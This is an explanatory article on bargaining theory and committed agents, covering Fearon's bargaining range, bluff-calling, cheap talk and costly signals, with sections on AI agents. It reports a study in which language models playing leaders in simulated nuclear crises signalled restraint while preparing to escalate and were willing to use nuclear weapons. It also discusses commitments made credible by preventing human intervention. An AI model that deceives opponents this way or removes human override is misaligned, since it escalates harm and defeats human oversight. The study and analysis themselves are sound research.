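# How Hidden Resolve Leads to Conflict With Committed Agents

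## Committed agents and the puzzle of costly conflict

In bargaining theory, a committed agent carries out a fixed policy even when that is against its interest at the moment. The usual example is an agent that will fight unless the other side meets a demand. The agent can be a person, a government, a company or a computer program, and the fight can be a war, a strike, a lawsuit or any other contest in which both sides lose something. A committed agent tends to do well when its opponent knows about the policy and believes the agent will follow it, because the opponent's best move is then to give way. If the opponent thinks the policy is a bluff, the agent gets no concession and has to fight.

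Economists and political scientists have studied such conflicts since the 1950s, mostly those involving unions, firms and states. AI researchers began studying them later. Software can follow a fixed policy more rigidly than a person can, and one program can in principle read another's code.

### The bargaining range

Fighting destroys things of value, so two sides who see a fight coming could agree beforehand on roughly what it would have settled and share what it would have destroyed. Yet wars recur, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out this puzzle with an example of two parties dividing $100.

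Call the money 100 units. If the parties agree on a split, each keeps its share. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them 20 units and which each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes all 100. For each side, then, a fight is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30.

A side that cares only about its average return should refuse any offer below 30. If a split gives one side between 30 and 70, the other side's share is also between 30 and 70, so both do better than they would by fighting. The set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is the bargaining range. Here it is 40 units wide, which is the total amount that fighting would destroy.

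More generally, suppose side A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. The range for A's share then runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, so a change in the sides' relative strength moves the range without shrinking it. If A's chance of winning rose to 70 percent, for example, a fight would be worth 50 to A and 10 to B, and A's share would have to fall between 50 and 90.

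Fearon needs three assumptions for this. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer an even chance at the whole prize to a sure half of it (a dislike of such gambles only widens the range). And the prize must be finely divisible. None of these is very demanding, and together they rule out the popular explanation that wars happen when both sides expect to gain from them. Both parties in the example expect a fight to leave them 30 units better off than having nothing, but some settlements would leave both better off than fighting.

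### Why rational sides fight anyway

On Fearon's account, essentially two things can keep rational parties from reaching a settlement inside the range.

One explanation is private information, which is what a side knows about itself that the other cannot observe, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose each party to the 100 units is sure it would win. Each then values a fight at 80, and no split gives both 80. Fully rational parties with the same facts would not disagree like this, so at least one must have facts the other lacks. They could share what they know and find a split that both prefer to fighting, but each gains from seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so its claims are hard to trust. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better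 intelligence and a good plan. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced how good its forces were, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

Hidden willingness to fight can also lead to war, even when the sides agree about who would win. A side that does not know how willing its opponent is to fight has to choose between a modest demand, which the opponent will surely accept, and a larger one, which it may refuse. The larger demand is often the better choice, even though it risks war.

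Fearon's other explanation is that the parties cannot commit to a settlement. Both can see a good bargain, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Suppose that in the dispute over 100 units, whoever strikes first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth 75 − 20 = 55 to either side. To remove the temptation to attack, a split would have to give each side at least 55, which is impossible with only 100 units. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight if something could hold them to it. A shift in power can cause the same problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is strong, so a declining state may attack now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later.

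Fearon accepts that a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, could in principle be a third explanation, but he gives it little weight in practice. Most disputes involve many issues, and the parties can usually add money or a concession elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery. Where leaders rule out such arrangements, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is usually the reason. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, drops the category altogether. War over an indivisible prize is itself a kind of lottery, but fighting leaves both parties worse off than a coin toss with the same odds. In the example, the toss would be worth 50 to each party, and a fight is worth 30. The parties can't rely on a toss because the loser may refuse to hand over the prize, which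 is again an inability to commit.

Powell also thinks that scholars rely too heavily on hidden information to explain conflict. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet they keep fighting. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Openness can therefore help prevent conflict only if there is a settlement that both sides would accept and keep once they know the truth about each other.

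### Resolve from payoffs and resolve from policy

Resolve is willingness to fight rather than concede, and it can come from two places that are easy to run together.

A side's payoffs can lead it to refuse an offer. If fighting cost side A only 5 units instead of 20, a fight would be worth 45 to A, so A would turn down an offer of 40. High stakes have the same effect, because Fearon's cost terms measure the cost of fighting relative to what a side stands to gain. A side that cares more about the prize therefore counts as having lower costs.

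Resolve can also come from a fixed policy, and an agent with such a policy is a committed agent. If A's cost is 20 again but its policy is to fight unless it gets 60, it will again turn down 40. It will even turn down 59, although fighting is worth only 30 to it.

An opponent who has just had an offer of 40 refused cannot tell these two versions of A apart. An offer of 46 would distinguish them, because A with low costs would accept it and A with the fixed policy would not. An agent can choose to adopt a fixed policy, or pretend to have adopted one, but it cannot lower its costs of fighting just by deciding to.

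The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since people often bind themselves to a policy by changing their own payoffs. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. He could make that true by moving his business away from the neighbourhood, but then the house would be worth less to him and he would have gained nothing. He could instead make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees the contract can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

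### What a commitment is for

The buyer's trick is attractive because nothing else determines which split the parties agree on. At least one party would retreat from any split inside the bargaining range if it had to, and the other party knows this. As Schelling puts it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Once one side can no longer retreat, only its opponent can avoid a fight. If A is bound to fight for 60 and B knows it, B agrees, because it gets 40 by agreeing and 30 by fighting. By the same reasoning, A can obtain anything up to just under 70. If A demands more than 70, B would rather fight than accept less than 30, however firmly it believes in A's commitment.

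Real negotiators commit themselves in similar ways. Union leaders who hope for a $2 raise may persuade their members that anything less would be a failure, so that the leaders could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to. A government may send negotiators whose position is fixed by law when the legislature will not meet again before the deadline. A principal can also send an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time, provided the other side can see that they are fixed.

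A commitment is irrevocable when neither the agent nor anyone who controls it can undo it before it takes effect, and this is hard to arrange. The buyer's bet, for example, can be cancelled. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The third party therefore does well to accept. Schelling observes that such contracts mostly move the negotiation to someone else, and that they bind only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has no reason to give in.

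An irrevocable commitment helps in bargaining only if the other side knows of it and believes it. Schelling calls the device "a needless surrender of flexibility" if the seller cannot see and understand it. A threat that its maker would rather not carry out succeeds only if it is believed, because carrying it out would not achieve its purpose. If B believes A's policy, A gets 60 without a fight. If B does not believe it and refuses the demand to find out whether A means it, A gets 30 from the fight and has given up the freedom to accept 50. Appearance can make a threat more believable. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, and that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

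### Agents whose policy is software

A designer can program a machine to be obstinate, and unless the designer also programs it to weigh costs, it will carry out a ruinous threat as readily as one that does it little harm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, build on this reasoning to argue that a leader can make a nuclear threat more believable by handing it to an automated system. They described a future Russian invasion of Estonia to a sample of British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, and varied the threat Russia used to try to keep NATO from helping Estonia. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones. All three studies gave some evidence that automation added credibility, but the evidence was not consistent. Survey answers about an imagined crisis are also a weak guide to what a cabinet would do in a real one.

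The nearest historical case is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the hazards that arise when many AI systems interact, treats it as an automatic and largely irrevocable commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as only semiautomated. When its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker, who could presumably have declined to use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives anyone who wants to be believed a reason to prevent human intervention.

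However, an agent is not committed just because it runs on software. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate. One looked passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Twenty-one role-played games are weak evidence of how AI agents would behave with real stakes, but they do show that an opponent could not safely infer these models' resolve from their announcements, any more than it could with human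 leaders.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices for AI agents, either built specially for them or adapted from escrow payments and legal contracts, because being unable to commit often prevents cooperation. But these devices can make threats credible as well as promises. Ransomware, for instance, is more profitable if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files.

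AI agents might differ from other bargainers because their policies exist as code, which another agent could in theory read before deciding whether to give way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that this kind of mutual transparency had found no practical applications as of early 2025. One should not expect greater intelligence alone to prevent costly conflict either, since bargaining under uncertainty fails because of the parties' incentives, not poor reasoning.

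Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask which conflicts between highly capable AI systems could be prevented by tools for making credible commitments and disclosing private information. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Their causes of conflict include hidden information and the inability to commit, as in Fearon, and also miscoordination, as when each side has bound itself to demand 60 of the 100 units. They add preferences that favour conflict, which Fearon sets aside by assuming that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake. According to the summary published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, agents that are good enough at commitment and disclosure can avoid some of these conflicts, but those abilities alone cannot prevent conflicts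 caused by miscoordination or by a preference for fighting. The summary also lists two obstacles to using these tools. Adopting them may be risky for an agent while several AI systems are competing early on, and credible commitment and disclosure face basic computational hurdles.

Political scientists have tended to give less weight to miscoordination. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to talk their way out of a pure coordination problem. His view is less reassuring for agents that can bind themselves before they talk. But when an opponent mistakes a committed agent for a bluffer, the problem is clearly hidden information. Both sides would have done better with a 60 to 40 split than by fighting, and they missed it only because the opponent didn't know the agent's policy was real.

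## How an unverified commitment gets called as a bluff

Suppose A demands 60 of the 100 units and says it is bound to fight if B refuses. B can concede and keep 40, or it can call, which means refusing the demand to find out whether A is serious. If A is committed, they fight, and each ends up with 30 on average. If A is bluffing, it backs down and lets B take 60, because the remaining 40 is better than the 30 it would expect from a fight.

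### When B should call

Let p be the probability, as B sees it, that A is committed. (The letter stood earlier for the chance of winning a fight, which is one half throughout this example.) Calling gives B 30 with probability p and 60 otherwise, so on average it is worth

30p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 30p.

Conceding is worth 40. B therefore does better by calling whenever p is below

(60 − 40) / (60 − 30) = 2/3.

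Suppose B puts p at 0.4 and has the odds right: of all the agents who make this claim, 40 percent are committed. Calling is then worth 48 to B, so B calls. A fight follows 40 percent of the time, and each fight destroys 40 units, so the average loss is 16 units. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

| Probability that A is committed | Value of calling to B | B's choice | Chance of a fight | Average loss |
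|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | call | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 54 | call | 20% | 8 |
| 0.4 | 48 | call | 40% | 16 |
| 0.6 | 42 | call | 60% | 24 |
| 0.7 | 39 | concede | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | concede | 0% | 0 |

B knows the payoffs and the odds, and it correctly picks the better bet, which is to call. But it can't tell bluffers from agents whose commitments are genuine, so it calls both, and when the commitment is genuine, both sides get 30. Over many disputes, calling raises B's average from 40 to 48 and lowers A's from 60 to 36.

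The table also shows that a little more credibility can make things worse. Below the threshold, B calls in any case, so when a larger share of the agents it calls are committed, more threats are carried out. Schelling wrote of threats that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," but this is true only once B is convinced. A committed agent that raises B's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 gains nothing, because B still calls.

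The threshold of 2/3 depends on the details of the example. If a bluffer who was called would hold out for an even split, B would gain less by calling and the threshold would fall to 1/2. It would also fall if fighting reduced B's payoff more, although the reduction would have to double to 40 before B was willing to concede at p = 0.4. If A asked for less and B's estimate stayed at 0.4, B would concede to any demand up to 52, since that would leave it at least the 48 it expects from calling. A partly believed commitment can therefore still benefit A, but not if A has already bound itself to demanding 60.

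The economist Vincent Crawford modelled a related problem in 1982. As *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises his model, a bargainer who tries to commit can still back out, but at a loss whose size only that bargainer knows. Crawford found that this secrecy can lead to disagreement. When the loss from backing out is unlikely to be large, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone) carries some risk of disagreement. A committed agent is the extreme case, because its loss would be so large that it never backs out. Crawford's result therefore fits the example, where B calls when it thinks commitment is fairly rare.

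B's ignorance causes the fight only because B would accept a demand for 60 if it knew the commitment was real. B would refuse a demand above 70 even if it were certain of the commitment (p = 1).

### Demanding more than every opponent will accept

In Fearon's model, the uninformed side makes the demand, whereas in the example so far the side with the secret makes it. One state seizes some territory, and the other, whose cost of fighting is hidden, either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. The first state must therefore choose between a safe demand and a larger, riskier one.

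To put this in terms of the 100 units, let B make the demand and let A be the side with the secret. Nobody is committed to anything yet. Each side has an even chance of winning, and a fight costs B 20. A's cost could be anything from 0 to 40 with equal likelihood, and only A knows it. A fight is worth 50 minus that cost to A, so A is sure to accept a demand that leaves it 50. If B demands 60, A is left with 40 and fights if its cost is below 10, which is the case a quarter of the time. B's average return is then

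0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5,

compared with 50 from the safe demand. A demand of 70 would bring war half the time and return only 50.

B's best demand is exactly 60. At 50, everyone accepts, so B gains almost a full unit by asking for one more. There is a 1 in 40 chance that the extra unit tips A into fighting, in which case B would lose 20 (the difference between 50 and the 30 that a fight is worth), or half a unit on average. B therefore gains by asking for more. At 60, only three quarters of opponents accept, so an extra unit is worth 0.75 on average. There is still a 1 in 40 chance that it tips A into fighting, but B would now lose 30, which also averages 0.75. Beyond 60, B loses by asking for more.

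Fearon's general result, which he labels Claim 2, applies the same reasoning to other distributions of the hidden cost. Let w be what the demanding side would win on average before costs (50 here), c its own cost of fighting, H(z) the probability that the opponent's cost is below z, and h the density of that distribution. The opponent fights if its cost is less than x − w. If the best demand x lies between the safe demand and the whole prize, it satisfies

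h(x − w) / (1 − H(x − w)) = 1 / (x − w + c).

The left side is the rate at which opponents who now accept would switch to fighting if the demand rose slightly. On the right, x − w + c is what the demanding side loses when an opponent switches. At a demand of 60, both sides equal 1/30.

Claim 2 assumes that the density of costs is positive throughout, including near zero, and that the hazard rate, the left side of the equation, never falls as the demand grows. Many common distributions meet the second condition. When both conditions hold, the best demand is unique, and it is the safe one only if h(0) is at least 1/c. In the example, h(0) is 1/40, so B would make the safe demand only if fighting cost it 40 or more. At a cost of 10, B would demand 65 and accept a 37.5 percent chance of war. Fearon concludes that there is always some risk of war if the demanding side's own cost is small enough.

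War is possible here because B can't rule out a very determined opponent. If B knew that A's cost was at least 10, with 10 to 40 equally likely, it would still demand 60, but every opponent would accept. If B knew A's cost exactly, it would demand exactly as much as A would concede, and there would be no war.

Fearon lists several wars that historians attribute to this kind of misjudgement. For example, North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea. He considers such explanations incomplete unless they show why the side that guessed wrong could not have learned the truth by asking.

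When B calls A's bluff by refusing its demand for 60, B is in effect demanding 60 for itself. A accepts that demand if it is uncommitted and fights if it is committed. As before, B is risking a fight for a better share, but the hidden information is now A's policy instead of its costs.

### Whether a better procedure could prevent the fight

Replacing B's single demand with an exchange of offers, as in real negotiations, may change the outcome less than one might expect. In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) studied disputes in which one side has private information and the value of a fight does not depend on how the parties bargain. They found that if neither side randomises and chance plays no further part, every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure has the same result as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. The weaker types of the informed side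 all settle on identical terms, and the stronger ones fight.

No type can get better terms peacefully without the others copying it. Suppose a procedure gave 45 to a determined A and 40 to a less determined one, both without any risk of war. The less determined A would behave like the determined one and collect 45. More rounds of talks therefore cannot reveal which type A is unless some types risk a fight. Letting the proposer withdraw an offer after the other side has accepted it doesn't help either, a result that Fey and Kenkel take from Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay's *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2013).

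Fey and Kenkel also show that no procedure is better for the uninformed side than an ultimatum. They therefore expected crises with ultimatums to end in war about as often as other crises, and they found no significant difference in the historical record. This supports their prediction only weakly, because noisy data would also tend to hide a difference.

Two procedures can still lead to different ultimatums, some riskier than others, so there might be a procedure with no risk. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, worked out when such a procedure exists. They allow both sides to have private information and place almost no limits on the procedure, which can include mediators, arbitration or any sequence of offers. But agreements must be voluntary, meaning that neither side has to accept less than it expects from fighting. To cover every procedure at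 once, they use the revelation principle, a theorem that any equilibrium of any procedure can be reproduced by a scheme in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such scheme can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

Whether a procedure can always keep the peace depends on what the sides are hiding. If they hide only their costs of fighting, and both know the odds of victory, some procedure always works. An arbitrator could make each side a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a share equal to its chance of winning. With even odds, that share is 50 units. A fight is worth 50 minus its cost, and the cost is never negative, so each side accepts, whatever its cost. In Fearon's version of the example, war is possible only because B can demand more than the arbitrator would give it, and doing so raises B's average payoff by just 2.5 units.

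Fey and Ramsay prove that if the costs of war can be as low as zero, a procedure that always avoids war must give every type of a side the same expected share, equal to that side's chance of winning. More generally, when only costs are hidden, some types expect to do better than others if and only if there is some chance of war. A determined side can therefore gain from its resolve only under a procedure that sometimes ends in war.

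If the sides hide their strength instead, peace is harder to guarantee. Fey and Ramsay's example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Few doubted that Israel would fight, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. In the dispute over 100 units, suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, and sides of equal strength have even odds. A strong side that does not know its opponent's strength therefore expects to win 70 percent of the time. If each side loses 10 units by fighting, whoever wins, a strong side values fighting at 60. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give weak sides as much as strong ones, or the weak would pose as strong. Each side would then need at least 60 units on average, or 120 in total, which is more than the 100 available.

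Fey and Ramsay prove that this happens whenever the total cost of fighting is below a certain threshold. The threshold is the share of fights that the strongest type of one side expects to win, plus the same figure for the other side, minus 100 percent. Here that is 70 + 70 − 100 = 40 percent of the prize, or 40 units. If the total cost is below 40, no procedure with voluntary agreements can always avoid war. If it is 40 or more, some procedure can, although others may still fail. A third party could make up the shortfall by paying both sides to settle, but when fighting costs little, the payment might have to be nearly as large as the prize.

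These theorems assume that a dispute ends in either a settlement or a war. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) adds measures in between, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for rebels. In the simpler models, when the hidden information is about costs, a side that expects more from war is at least as likely to end up in one as a side that expects less. With these options, it may be less likely to end up in a war, or may get a worse settlement.

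### Why an even split does not satisfy a committed agent

Although A's commitment is a matter of resolve, not strength, the result that an arbitrator can deal with hidden costs does not cover it. That result relies on every type preferring an even split to a fight. This is true of any agent whose resolve comes from its costs, even one that could fight for free, but an agent bound to demand 60 refuses 50. To make such an agent fit the model, one would have to say that a fight is worth 60 to it and so has a cost of minus 10, but Fey and Ramsay assume that costs are never negative.

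If A is the only side that might be committed, a settlement can still keep the peace whether or not A is committed, but it has to give A 60. Any uncommitted A would claim to be committed if that brought it more, so every A has to get 60, including the 60 percent who are bluffing in the main example. B would accept 40 if the only alternative were a fight. But B can also call by refusing the settlement, and an A that is bluffing will then back down. An arbitrator could prevent this only by making sure that any refusal led to a fight, even with an A that would much rather take 40 than fight.

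If both sides might be bound to demand 60, no procedure can always prevent a fight, because two such agents need 120 units and there are only 100. If each side is committed with probability 0.4, independently of the other, both are committed in 16 percent of disputes, and all of those end in a fight. Learning that the other side is committed doesn't help then, because neither side can change its demand. Schelling describes a buyer and a seller who bargain by post and are bound by any offer they sign. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, and the seller's price is higher than the buyer's, there can be no sale, however clearly the letters are written.

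## Why a claim to be committed is not believed

A committed A has good reason to tell B that it is committed before B decides whether to call. But an A that would back down also gains if B believes this, so it will make the same claim, and B cannot tell from the claim which kind of A it faces.

### Announcements that cost nothing

Fearon takes his model in which the uninformed side makes the demand and adds one step before the demand. In that step, the side with the hidden cost of fighting can announce anything about what it would fight for. The announcement itself doesn't change anyone's payoffs.

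In the dispute over 100 units, A's cost of fighting was anywhere from 0 to 40, and B's best demand was 60, which a quarter of As would fight over. Suppose B would demand only 50 from an A that claimed a cost below 10. An A with a cost of 5 values a fight at 45, so it would make the claim and keep 50 units in peace. An A with a cost of 30 values a fight at only 20 and would have accepted the demand for 60. It would make the same claim, because it would then keep 50 units instead of 40. Every A, regardless of its real cost, does best to make the claim that brings the smallest demand, so B learns nothing from the claim and goes back to demanding 60.

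Fearon proves this for announcements of any kind. Unless the demanding side picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

Economists call such announcements cheap talk, and cheap talk is sometimes useful. Two people who want to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be. Fearon points to a model by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which cheap talk can credibly show, even in bargaining, that someone is willing to negotiate seriously. He also allows that a side may tell the truth to protect its reputation for honesty if it expects enough similar disputes in future. His argument applies when every type wants the other side to believe the same thing, as in a single dispute over a fixed prize, where every type of A wants B to believe that it will fight.

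### Warnings and concealment in July 1914

In July 1914 German leaders secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders already expected Russia to say such things whether or not it meant to fight. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

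By 26 July the ambassador in London was reporting that Britain might join France and Russia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, now worried about the opposite mistake, that Britain and France might take German mobilisation for a bluff and answer with a bluff of their own by promising Russia their support.

Bethmann also had reason to hide his intentions. If Germany looked like the aggressor, he risked losing the Social Democrats' support at home and turning British opinion against him. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer easily back down.

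A side may understate its resolve as well as exaggerate it, either to avoid blame, as Bethmann did, or to keep its opponent from preparing. A committed agent usually wants the other side to know about its commitment, but for the same reasons it may keep quiet about when and how it would fight. B therefore can't safely treat mild language as a sign that A will give way.

It is less certain how much misjudged resolve contributed to the war. It contributed only if German leaders would have held back if they had believed the warnings, and Fearon acknowledges that an important school of historians thinks Germany wanted the war.

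### How often an uncommitted agent bluffs

In the earlier version of the dispute, every uncommitted A claimed to be bound, because it had no other option. Suppose it can instead admit that it is free to compromise, in which case the two sides split the 100 units evenly. The possible results are then as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B concedes | B calls |
|---|---|---|
| Committed A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |
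| Uncommitted A bluffs and demands 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 |
| Uncommitted A admits it is free | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

As before, 40 percent of As are committed, and B knows this. If no uncommitted A bluffed, every claim would be genuine and B would always concede. An uncommitted A would then get 60 by bluffing instead of 50, so uncommitted As would start doing it. If they all bluffed, only 40 percent of claims would be genuine and B would call every time. A bluffer would then get only 40 and would do better to admit the truth. In equilibrium, then, only some uncommitted As bluff, and B calls some claims and concedes to others.

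Let b be the share of uncommitted As that bluff. B is willing to do either only if calling and conceding are worth the same to it, which happens when two thirds of claims are genuine:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6b) = 2/3, so b = 1/3.

Let q be the share of claims that B calls. An uncommitted A is willing to do either only if a bluff is worth the same 50 units as an admission:

60(1 − q) + 40q = 50, so q = 1/2.

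In 100 such disputes, A is committed in 40, bluffs in 20 and settles for an even split in the other 40. B challenges 30 of the 60 claims to be committed, of which 20 are true and 10 are bluffs. Fights therefore occur in 20 percent of disputes and destroy 8 units on average. That is half the loss in the earlier version, where nobody could gain by admitting the truth.

The committed A gets 60 half the time and 30 the other half, an average of 45, which is less than the 50 an uncommitted A gets. If B could recognise the commitment, the committed A would always get 60, so the bluffers reduce its average by 15 units.

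More forceful language would not help a committed A. Suppose a certain wording led B to call only 40 percent of the time. A bluff with that wording would be worth 52, so every uncommitted A would use it. Only 40 percent of the agents using it would then be committed, and B would go back to calling every time.

The committed A would not do better if commitment were rarer, either. As long as fewer than two thirds of As are committed, there is one bluffer for every two committed agents, and B calls half of all claims. If only 20 percent were committed, fights would fall to 10 percent of disputes, but each committed agent would still average 45.

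B can stand for a population of opponents, half of whom call, so nobody has to toss a coin. But the result depends on B rewarding honesty. If B used A's admission that it isn't committed to push A down to 40, A would lose nothing by bluffing. Every A would then claim to be committed, and the average loss would return to 16.

### Costly signals

B's calling rate also depends on what happens to a bluffer who is caught. If a caught bluffer got 20 units instead of 40, B would need to call only a quarter of claims to make bluffing worth no more than an admission, and fights would fall to 10 percent. A committed agent would therefore like its claim to carry a penalty that a bluffer would not want to bear.

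In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can sink costs by paying up front for something they can't recover whatever happens afterwards, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer if they don't carry out the threat, for example by making it in public so that voters will punish them for backing down.

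Suppose a committed A publicly burns 10 units before making its demand, and B concedes to anyone who does this. A bluffer who copied it would end up with 60 − 10 = 50, the same as it would get by admitting that it is uncommitted. The bluffer therefore has no reason to copy, and B can take the burnt units as proof of commitment. There are no fights, so the only loss is the 10 units that the committed 40 percent burn, or 4 units on average. The signal separates the types because only an uncommitted A can fall back on an even split. But a committed A has to burn at least 10 units to remove the gain from bluffing, which leaves it with no more than 50.

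Tying hands, by contrast, can turn a bluffer into a committed agent, much as the enforceable bet committed Schelling's house buyer. Suppose A pledges to forfeit 15 units to a third party if it backs down. A committed A never forfeits them, because it never backs down. If B refuses, an uncommitted A that has made the pledge would get 40 − 15 = 25 by backing down and 30 by fighting, so it fights. If every B gives way to a pledge, every A will make one and collect 60 without a fight.

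That peace lasts only as long as every B gives way. Suppose three in ten Bs are themselves bound to refuse anything less than half, although they would accept an even split. B's type is hidden too, so A has to choose before it knows which B it faces. The outcomes are now:

| What A can do | Chance of a fight | Committed A's average | Uncommitted A's average | Average loss, including burnt units |
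|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 20% | 45 | 50 | 8 |
| Burn 4 units | 12% | 47 | 50 | 6.4 |
| Pledge 15 units | 30% | 51 | 51 | 12 |

Burning 4 units is now enough to deter bluffers, because three in ten Bs would refuse them anyway. An A that makes the pledge gets 60 from seven in ten Bs and fights the other three, for an average of 51. This is slightly better than an even split, so every A makes the pledge. Many of the resulting fights involve As that would have been content with 50.

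Fearon's signalling model has the same pattern. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. In the example, each A gains a little from the pledge, and the Bs bear the losses. Fearon also notes as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real crisis.

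A pledge can separate committed from uncommitted As only if more than a third of Bs would refuse it. Uncommitted As would then prefer the even split, while committed As would fight whenever they met a B who refused. The pledge is thus informative only when there is a substantial danger of having to fight. In his earlier article, Fearon draws a similar conclusion about states. A signal is informative only if a less resolved state might not want to send it, and actions that risk war easily meet this condition. A rational state may therefore run a real risk of war to show that it would fight. In 1914, when leaders saw large advantages in striking first, it took relatively few such signals to commit both sides to war.

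An AI agent could send some of these signals but not others. The signals Fearon lists for governments are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and exposing leaders to political punishment at home. A software agent has no voters to punish it. It could destroy money or computing credits it controls, which would be a sunk cost, or place a deposit with a third party who keeps it if the agent backs down. Either would discourage bluffing only if whoever decides whether to bluff minds the loss. That may be the agent's owner, and the other side may not know how much the money matters to the owner. Reputation restrains software less than it restrains a state, since an owner can retire an agent known for bluffing and start a copy under another name. The agent could also alter its own program so that it cannot back down, but this would work as a signal only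 if B could inspect the program.

### How people respond to costly signals

Theory assumes that the receiver will draw the right conclusion from a costly signal. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested this in three controlled experiments in which participants could pay to back up a threat. Participants randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But the receivers did not back down as the signallers expected. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports that they were equally likely to give way whether or not the signaller had paid. Free threats were already fairly effective, deterring 51 percent of receivers in an online version and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT.

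The 2016 signal had a low cost, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. For the later paper, Quek varied the cost. The 1,707 participants, American adults recruited online, read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of signal at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

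Besides sunk costs and tied hands, Quek tested two further kinds of signal. Instalment costs are fixed payments that fall due later, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are payments made in advance that the signaller gets back, wholly or partly, if it carries out the threat. A state that buys weapons before a crisis, for example, has less left to pay if it goes to war. The average ratings were:

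| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

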